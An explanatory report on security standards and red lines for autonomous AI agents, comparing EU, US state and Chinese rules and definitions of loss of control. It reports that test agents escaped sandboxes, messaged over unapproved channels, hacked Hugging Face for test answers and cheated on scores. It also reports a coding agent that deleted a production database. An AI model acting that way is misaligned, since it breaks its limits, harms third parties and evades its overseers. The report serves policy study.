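# Security standards and red lines for autonomous AI systems: writing, testing, certifying and enforcing them

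## Autonomous AI, standards and red lines: the basic terms

Autonomous AI systems carry out long tasks with little human supervision. Most are built on large language models. They write and run software, search the web, send messages and operate other programs. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies are now writing rules for them. Some are security standards, which set out the protections developers or users must have in place. Others are red lines, which set out things a system must never do or purposes nobody may use it for. Both depend on terms that people use loosely, and "loss of control" causes the most trouble.

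### From model to agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an AI agent when a developer connects it to software, called a harness, that acts on its output. The harness gives the model a task and a set of tools, such as a web browser, command line or email account. It runs each command the model produces and feeds the result back as new text. The model then produces the next command, and the loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it. Most harnesses also supply memory (notes or files that carry over from one step to the next) and credentials (passwords and digital keys that identify the agent to other computers and give it access).

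An agent's action space is the set of tools, systems and data it can reach. Its autonomy is how much it may decide and do without a person's approval. The two can vary separately. An agent that tidies a single folder without asking has a lot of autonomy but a tiny action space. One that is connected to a company's bank account and needs a signature for every payment has a large action space but little autonomy. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, similarly distinguish affordances, the resources and opportunities that an environment offers a system, from permissions, its authorisations to use them. Permissions are usually easier to change than affordances.

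When a model becomes an agent, the risk shifts from bad output to bad actions. A person who reads a chatbot's faulty command can decide not to run it, whereas an agent runs the command itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says agent failures can do more harm mainly because people have fewer chances to step in. Old weaknesses also become more dangerous. Somebody who hides instructions in a web page may get a chatbot to give a wrong answer, but may get an agent to send or delete a file. Agents that share the same underlying model may also all fail in the same way at once, although the Report found little evidence of this so far from systems in real use.

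A test of the model alone can therefore reveal little about the agent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in one security evaluation, a model's tendency to compromise the surrounding infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran inside the ordinary ChatGPT harness with its standing instructions. This is the company's own measurement, on a single evaluation, and "could fall" describes a favourable case. Even so, a difference of that size makes it hard to call a model safe or unsafe without naming the harness. Regulation only partly accounts for this. The European Union's code for the most advanced models covers models but not the systems built on them, though developers following it are expected to consider the surrounding software when they assess risk. The European Commission treats a model's autonomy and use of tools as possible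 grounds for stricter classification, and describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

### Controls, failure rates and prohibitions

An AI agent that handles refunds for a shop could be subject to three kinds of rule. A security standard might require that the agent's credentials expire every hour and that a separate system log each payment. An auditor can check this standard by looking for those controls. A performance requirement might be that the agent sends no more than one refund in ten thousand to the wrong person. This limits how often failures happen but doesn't forbid them entirely, so checking it means counting errors over many trials. A red line might be that the agent must never alter its own payment log, however much time or money an exception would save.

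The same evidence can mean different things under a performance requirement and a red line. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a Eurasia Review opinion article on military uses of AI. That is a failure rate of about 8%, which may or may not be within the limit set by a performance requirement. Under a red line, the rate hardly matters because each of the 10 runs included at least one breach.

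Of the three, performance requirements are the least developed for advanced AI. Aviation and nuclear power have long used numerical limits on risk, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI companies' safety frameworks typically lack them. These frameworks rely mostly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company promises extra safeguards or a halt. At the highest level in its framework, for example, OpenAI promises to stop further development until its safeguards meet a stated standard. Capability thresholds differ from red lines because a model can cross a threshold without having done anything wrong. A fairly weak agent with the wrong permissions can also do something forbidden without reaching a threshold.

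Red lines come in two forms. A use red line restricts what people may do with AI, such as a ban on governments using it for social scoring. A behavioural red line restricts what the system itself may do, such as copying itself to another computer without permission. Use red lines have long been familiar in law because there is a person to hold responsible. For behavioural red lines, rule-makers must still decide whether the developer, the company running the agent or the person who set the task is responsible for a breach.

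### How binding a rule is

The instruction "Keep a log of everything the agent does" could appear word for word in documents with very different legal force. In voluntary guidance, it is advice. The South-East Asian group ASEAN, for example, has published voluntary guidance on generative AI, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. A technical standard is a more exact specification, agreed on by a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and precise enough for two auditors to check the same thing. It still binds only those who adopt it or whose customers insist on it.

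A standard becomes binding when a law requires compliance with it. In the United States, for example, a private association writes the National Electrical Code, and states and cities then adopt it into law. The text may not change, but an inspector can now stop the work. A statute is an act of a legislature that creates duties directly, usually in broad terms. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, for example, Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but does not specify how many hours or days that is.

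The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it sets out one way of meeting duties that are legally binding. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, which describes its safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company may demonstrate compliance by other means. A company that declines to sign is still bound by any duties it has under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, and the Commission has had powers to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the safety chapter may also shape what people outside Europe expect of AI developers, which is a common way for voluntary documents to gain influence.

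### Two definitions of loss of control

The Code also provides one of the two most widely used definitions of loss of control. Its text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, refers to risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The other definition comes from the International AI Safety Report, whose 2025 edition described systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition describes regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible".

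| | EU Code of Practice | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| What has failed | Reliable direction, modification or shutdown; one is enough | Everyone's control over the system |
| Way back | Plays no part in the definition | No clear path (2025); extremely costly or impossible (2026) |
| A coding agent deletes a database against instructions | Covered | Outside the definition |

The example in the last row is real. Stix and colleagues compared the Code with the Report's 2025 wording and pointed to a coding system that wiped a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. Its users had clearly lost the ability to direct it reliably, which is enough to meet the Code's wording. But they could still stop it, so the case falls outside the Report's definition even on a generous reading. The same is true of a system that cheats to get a high score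 on a test. The 2026 edition of the Report explicitly distinguishes loss of control from the unintended behaviour of today's systems.

The Code's definition has limited reach in practice because it belongs to a list of systemic risks. Under the Code, doubts are resolved using the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which includes a significant impact on the European market. One deleted database fits the words "reliably direct" but would hardly count as a systemic risk by itself. The Code therefore covers partial failures mainly as signs of a larger danger, and a company could reasonably argue that many small failures create no separate duty.

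Other papers' definitions of loss of control cover the same range. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the narrow sense, in which there is "no clear path to regaining control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) does too, because catastrophes need their own emergency plans. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) is closer to the Code, treating control as lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) goes broadest, accepting that a chatbot getting round one of its own restrictions is technically a case. It also quotes a policy practitioner who calls the term "poorly defined to date". Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reports that the term had no established definition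 for AI in Chinese.

Part of the confusion may come from the word "control" itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that even long discussions of the subject rarely define control before asking how people might lose it. It ties control to setting and achieving goals, and on that view the potential for people to lose some control through AI has long existed. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, borrow an older definition from a safety engineering method used in safety-critical industries, in which control is lost when a system leaves the bounds its operators set for safe operation. This definition is probably more useful for writing a standard, because the bounds must be written down before anyone can say that a system has left them.

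Stix and colleagues grade loss of control by severity instead of settling on one definition. They call a harmful but easily contained event a deviation. Bounded loss of control means great damage that people can still contain, though perhaps only with great effort or expense, and strict loss of control means permanent harm on the scale of human extinction. They set the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure they took from a US government risk assessment and adjusted for inflation. The scale rests on little evidence, since they found only 12 scenarios in 130 works that were concrete enough to plot. They also used the same economic estimate for how severe an event is and for how hard it is to stop, so their graph cannot show a severe event that is easy to stop or a minor one that is hard to stop. Still, the scale lets people disagree about an event's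 size without also disagreeing about what to call it.

The choice of definition affects how rules would work. If a rule required loss of control in the Report's sense to be reported, the duty would begin too late for a report to help much. A ban that used the Code's definition, read literally, would cover many events that have already happened. US officials use the term "control incident" for some of the cases between these two definitions. It means a significant action by an agent that nobody instructed and that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight.

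### The Hugging Face incident

These distinctions became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. In each task, an agent must exploit a weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. To find the upper limit of the models' abilities, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards that normally block such work. It placed the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, with no direct access to the internet.

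The agents exchanged messages through an unapproved channel, reached the internet, and began looking for the test answers on other people's systems. According to OpenAI's first statement (2026), the models inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the solutions, and broke in to get them. Of the tasks that came up on the agents' message board, 93% were from the unsolved 198. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the answer they needed by cheating, but had found a public description of the test that suggested a stricter marking scheme than the one OpenAI was using.

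About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), which drew on an outside investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Some agents that came across the board did not join in. At Hugging Face, the intruders reached internal credentials, a database, several computing clusters and five customer datasets that seemed related to the test (Dubach, 2026, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

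The attack also affected outsiders other than Hugging Face. The agents used a program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, as a base for the attack. Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised, according to a revised written account quoted by Fortune (2026). OpenAI said the agents had also entered four accounts on four other services, using credentials left exposed on the internet. The agents gained administrator rights over a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected.

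The slow response is in some ways more troubling than the break-in. One OpenAI team had noticed agents using the message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. Hugging Face found the intrusion on its systems, went to the police and published an account on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 20 July, a day after another alert, OpenAI traced the attack to its own test, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

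Whether this incident counts as loss of control depends on the definition. Observers quoted by Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, called it the first real-world instance. They have a strong case under the Code's definition, since the agents had been acting outside their instructions for weeks. It does not meet the Report's definition, because OpenAI stopped the runs and locked the main model away once it understood what was happening. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" that shows loss-of-control incidents are possible. The known damage looks like a deviation on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose. This was partly due to luck in the choice of target, and Booth notes that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

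Officials reacted cautiously. Three US agencies with cybersecurity duties did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to its report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for mandatory independent testing and disclosure of security incidents. By the end of July a second company, Anthropic, had disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during tests. EU officials said both developers had informed the Commission before going public, The Financial Express reported. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would look at regulation if it seemed likely to help, and the country's data regulator said it was monitoring developments, according to ITPro's *Reports*. The White House invited the leading companies to discuss safeguards that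 were expected to remain voluntary. In September the Commission responded more sharply to a separate case, in which OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German wiki to pass messages. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said incident reports are "not just a tick-box", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

Shinde (2026) writes in *As AI agents grow more autonomous, India faces a safety-regulation test* that many in the industry saw the Hugging Face break-in as AI models crossing a red line. The article does not identify a written prohibition that the agents had breached, which fairly reflects the state of the rules at the time. To close that gap, rules must specify what a company running such agents has to do, from how strongly it isolates them to when staff must stop a test. They must also specify what is forbidden outright and to whom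 the prohibition applies. There also has to be a way to tell whether a company and its agents comply, which took OpenAI more than three weeks after the June alert, even with full access to its own machines.

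## Legal duties in the European Union and the United States

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest binding law that applies to AI agents, although its definitions do not mention them. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, so guides from before that summer often give outdated dates. To determine its duties for an agent, a company has to check, in order, whether Article 5 of the Act prohibits the practice, whether the use counts as high-risk, and whether the agent runs on a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The high-risk and systemic-risk categories carry separate duties, and both can apply to the same agent. In the United States, the nearest equivalents are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which apply only to companies that develop the most advanced models.

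Most duties under the AI Act fall on a provider or a deployer. A provider develops or commissions an AI system and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its professional work. The amended text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also covers companies outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU. It excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

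### Why agents have no category of their own

The EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, including decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments. This definition covers both a program that only recommends films and an agent that issues refunds without human supervision.

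The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act has no separate category for agents because its existing categories are broad enough to cover them. An agent will typically be an AI system with a general-purpose model inside it, so the rules for both already apply. The Commission adds that it cannot be more precise because people use the word "agent" too loosely. In April 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, similarly said that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems, while the Commission's AI Office was still assessing the new risks (Bertuzzi, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*, 2026).

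The Act sorts systems largely by what people use them for. It imposes few duties for a highly autonomous agent that books meeting rooms, but many for a simple program that scores people's credit. Autonomy also matters for some rules. Human oversight of a high-risk system must match the system's level of autonomy, and the Commission considers autonomy when it adds new uses to the high-risk list. The Commission may add uses only within the eight areas already on the list. General software engineering is not one of them, so classifying coding agents as high-risk as a group would probably require new legislation.

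The Act is also weak on testing before release. It does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. An agent that escapes from an internal test, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face break-in, fits neither category well. The Act describes real-world testing as a planned exercise to gather data, which an escape is not. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to deal with risks that stem from development. But the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before release, so a developer could argue that the duty had not yet begun.

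### What Article 5 prohibits

Article 5 is a list of use red lines already in law. It prohibits:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm, or exploiting their age, disability or social or economic situation to the same effect
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
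- building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting individuals by biometric data to infer matters such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions
- generating intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

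A company that breaches any of these faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

Every ban in Article 5 concerns something that people supply or do. None forbids an agent to copy itself, hide its actions or resist being switched off. This pattern is usual elsewhere too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied jurisdictions without a leading AI developer, including the EU, and found that bans on how people use AI outnumber bans on what a system can do by almost four to one. The paper argues that enforcement therefore has to wait for harm.

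The ban on manipulation comes closest to a behavioural red line. It applies when a system has the "objective, or the effect" of distorting someone's behaviour, so an AI sales agent could breach it even if its provider intended no harm to customers. The Commission says compliance may require safeguards in the design of agents. However, the Act also refers to "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive techniques, so it is debatable whether the ban covers a model that learned deceptive tactics in training.

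Some of the prohibitions are less absolute than the term "red line" suggests. The rule on police use of live biometric identification is in practice closer to a licensing scheme with a ban as the default. Police may use it to look for abducted or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. They need authorisation from a court or an independent authority, but in an emergency they may start first and request it within 24 hours.

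### The ban on nudification apps

The newest prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026. They cover "nudification" apps, which produce realistic intimate images of real people without consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if its system's purpose is to produce such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and the provider has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of producing such material, so producing an image by accident is not a violation.

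The recitals (explanatory notes at the start) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) give examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of misuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The red line therefore includes something like a performance requirement for image generators that also have lawful uses. A provider with good safeguards can stay within the law even if a determined user occasionally gets past them. Where national law permits it, the recitals also leave room for testers to try to produce child sexual abuse material when checking compliance, which the ban would otherwise hinder.

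### When a use is high-risk

A system can be high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, and that product needs an outside conformity assessment before sale. It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit and public benefits), law enforcement, migration, courts and elections.

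A system on the Annex III list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for an assessment. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

General-purpose agents are hard to classify under this scheme because classification depends on the purpose the provider states, and a company selling an agent that can operate any website may not state one. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May for consultation, would treat high-risk uses as intended if the provider's materials present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not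 be enough if the advertising showed the agent sorting CVs.

Under a strict reading, this could make many general-purpose agents high-risk by default. The guidelines are not binding, even once final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading. A customer that gives a general-purpose agent a high-risk purpose becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then give that customer technical information and access, unless it had clearly specified that customers were not to turn its system into a high-risk one.

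### Human oversight and robustness

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

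Much of this wording suits a system that gives advice. An overseer can disregard a recommendation, but an agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each action. Its closest requirement is for biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though it allows exceptions for policing and border control. A regulator who wanted to require approval before an agent's irreversible actions would have to argue that oversight could not be "effective" without it. That argument is reasonable, but Article 14 does not settle whether it is correct.

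Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, particularly those that arise from interacting with people or other systems. Permitted methods include backup and fail-safe plans. The systems must also withstand outsiders who try to alter their behaviour, for example by poisoning the training data or crafting inputs that cause the model to make mistakes. This requirement should cover instructions hidden in a web page.

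Article 15's cybersecurity rules protect the system from outsiders, so they are less useful when the agent is the intruder. A regulator would have to rely on Article 9, which requires providers to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduce them to an acceptable level. Article 9 also requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. This is a performance requirement, but the Act gives no numbers.

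### New dates and late standards

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed those for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A system already in service when its date arrives is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Companies therefore have some incentive to launch early. The advantage may not last long for agents, since developers often replace the underlying model, but this depends largely on which changes count as significant.

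Late standards were one reason for the delay. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Without one, each provider has to decide for itself what "effectively overseen" or "appropriate" robustness means and defend its answer. The draft on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment only in October 2025. In July 2026, the EU said that the delayed standards and slow preparations by national authorities had contributed to higher compliance costs than expected. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready.

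### Models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations has the high-impact capabilities that make it a systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate other models as systemic risks on its own initiative.

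Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its infrastructure against intrusion. In the non-EU jurisdictions they studied, Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty on model developers to carry out evaluations.

The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not list loss of control, but the Code of Practice includes it among four risks that every signatory must assess. The other three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and harmful manipulation. Barrett and colleagues reproduce the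 Code's list of possible sources of loss of control, which includes deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to having goals changed.

Signatories must write a safety framework, test for each of the four risks, and give the AI Office a report on the model before releasing it. They have to consider how well the model can act autonomously and plan over long periods, what tools it will have and how much human oversight there will be. Their safeguards may include measures for interactions between agents, such as ways to identify an agent and tools to monitor incidents. The Code also sets the reporting deadlines that Article 55 lacks, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including a model copying its own weights out of the company.

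The Code does not define an unacceptable level of loss-of-control risk. Each developer sets its own risk tiers and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office can challenge that explanation, but it has no common limit to hold developers to. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers where those discussions fall short. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is less than half the maximum for breaching Article 5.

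### California and New York

US federal arrangements for access to models before release are formally voluntary, so the binding duties written for frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. One way such an incident can happen is that a model evades the control of its developer or user.

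SB 53 counts both loss of control and deception as "critical safety incidents", but only under narrow conditions. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts if a model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The list also includes harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, and theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury. Developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

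The Hugging Face break-in would not have qualified as loss of control under this law, because nobody was hurt. Whether it would qualify as deception depends on whether using an unapproved message board amounts to deceiving the developer, and on how much evidence of catastrophic risk the episode provides. OpenAI could argue either way. Gomez and colleagues compared SB 53 with the EU's rules and, according to a summary by Schwab and colleagues, identified several gaps in incident reporting. There is no duty to report near misses, no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report, and no route for escalating a case because the harm would be irreversible. The first two gaps matter most for agents, which may have frequent small failures before a large one.

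California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. A large developer violates the law if it doesn't follow its own published framework, so a promise to halt at a certain capability threshold may be legally enforceable. This is probably the law's most important feature for red lines, although a company can limit its liability by promising less.

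Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that made it less demanding. The amendments brought it close to California's law and adopted most of that law's definitions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

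| | EU (Act and Code) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage | Presumed above 10^25 operations; others by designation | Above 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million revenue | Large developers, on similar tests to California's |
| Loss of control | A risk to assess under the Code; absent from the Act's incident list | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Largely follows California |
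| Usual reporting deadline | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The American penalties are very small relative to the companies' revenue. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would face a maximum penalty of about $600 million in Europe and $1 million for a single violation in California.

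### Example: an agent that rejects job applicants

Suppose a retailer in Lyon subscribes to an agent that reads job applications, scores the candidates and sends rejections without anyone checking them. A software firm sells the agent, which runs on a large model from a third company. The retailer is the deployer and the software firm is the provider.

| | Today | Added from 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
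| Retailer | Support staff's understanding of AI; no inferring of emotions; data protection law | Appoint competent overseers; monitor the agent and suspend it if it presents a risk; keep logs for at least six months; tell applicants |
| Software firm | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI; mark generated text | Risk management, testing, logging, oversight and robustness; conformity assessment and registration |
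| Model developer | Give the software firm technical documentation; systemic-risk duties if the model qualifies | No new duties from the hiring use alone |

The most important limit on the retailer today comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, rather than the AI Act. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. The recitals give online recruitment without human involvement as an example. Unless one of the law's narrow exceptions applies, a person must make a real decision before the retailer sends a rejection.

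The software firm's transparency duties are also in force. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that, since 2 August 2026, chatbots and other interactive systems have had to tell users they are dealing with AI. This rule clearly covers an agent that answers applicants' questions. It less clearly covers one that sends a single rejection email, but the email's text still needs a machine-readable mark.

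In 2027, the AI Act adds nothing until 2 December, when the agent becomes high-risk because Annex III expressly lists systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates. Having a manager approve the rejections may satisfy the GDPR, but the agent would probably still be high-risk. Angene notes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (2026) that hiring tools may be high-risk where they materially influence decisions, even if a human has the final word. The scoring is also likely to count as profiling, which would rule out the exemptions. As a private employer, the retailer would not usually need the fundamental rights impact assessment that the Act requires of public bodies.

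The high-risk duties do not apply to this agent if the software firm put it on the market before December 2027 and never significantly changes its design. If the retailer had instead used an ordinary office agent to screen applicants, and that agent was sold with a clear and consistent exclusion of hiring, the retailer would become the provider. It would have to carry out the conformity assessment of a system it did not build, without any right to the original provider's documentation. Either company could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for neglecting its high-risk duties, with lower ceilings for smaller firms.

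If the retailer were in New York City, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would place any duty on it, because it does not develop frontier models. A city law in force since 2023 would probably matter more. It requires employers to get an independent bias audit before using automated tools that substantially replace human judgement in hiring, and to notify candidates.

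## China's rules and standards for AI agents

China has begun to write documents specifically for AI agents, which the EU and the American states regulate through general AI rules. On 8 May 2026, three central government bodies issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. In September, China's main cybersecurity standards committee published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which has an appendix on managing agents. Neither document is a law, and a company that runs an agent in China still gets most of its enforceable duties from older statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

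### Which documents bind companies

Companies in China must obey statutes that the national legislature passes and measures that ministries issue under them. These measures include the generative AI services rules that took effect in August 2023 and the April 2026 rules on "anthropomorphic interactive services", which are mostly companion chatbots. The April rules require security assessments and algorithm filings, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*. China has no general AI statute yet. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the State Council, China's cabinet, called for faster progress on AI legislation in its 2026 work plan. In August a senior foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into a broader law, according to The Straits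 Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

Documents with "opinions" in the title have less force. Central bodies use them to set goals and assign work, usually leaving the binding detail for later. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), which the government carries on its website, describes the May document as "implementation guidelines". Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a legal analysis for companies, classes it as a policy document.

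The prefix on a Chinese standard shows whether it is mandatory. GB alone means a mandatory national standard, and the Standardization Law forbids companies to sell products or provide services that do not meet it. GB/T means a recommended standard and GB/Z a guidance document. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Trade associations also write voluntary "group standards". One of these, the China Software Industry Association's *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025), took effect seven months before the Opinions came out. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), the cybersecurity committee, issues frameworks and practice guides that are only advisory.

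Ideas often start in the advisory documents and later reach the binding ones. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) called the second version of the Framework a standards roadmap. A column in the Korean newspaper OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, predicts that the third version will lead to national standards, then to detailed rules for each industry and finally to companies' own procedures.

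Advice can affect a company even before it becomes a standard. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), said the Framework is not mandatory but regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising companies. Existing law also applies. Mondaq gives the example of a customer-service agent that should only look up orders but has permission to issue refunds, and issues one. The company could be liable for failing to set reasonable limits on the agent's permissions, whatever the status of the Opinions. It may also be at a disadvantage in court if it cannot show who authorised an action.

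### Three kinds of decision

Three bodies issued the Opinions: the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet; the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy; and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. They want agents to spread quickly. Of the 38 numbered items in the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, 19 list places to use agents, from power grids to courts, and ten concern safety and governance. An earlier State Council plan set a target of more than 70% adoption for agents and smart devices by 2027.

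Item 6 deals with autonomy. It asks for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation and decisions that the agent may make alone. The ministries give no examples, but for an agent that does a household's shopping the division might look like this:

| Kind of decision | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Reserved to the user | Taking out a loan to pay for a purchase |
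| Needs the user's authorisation | Paying for an order |
| Left to the agent | Comparing prices and filling the basket |

Users keep the right to know what the agent decides by itself and to have the final say. The agent must also stay within the scope of the user's authorisation, which is the closest the Opinions come to a behavioural red line. The Opinions don't list things an agent must never do, although the ministries call for a system with clear "bottom lines and red lines" and a CAC official told the press that the document clarifies them.

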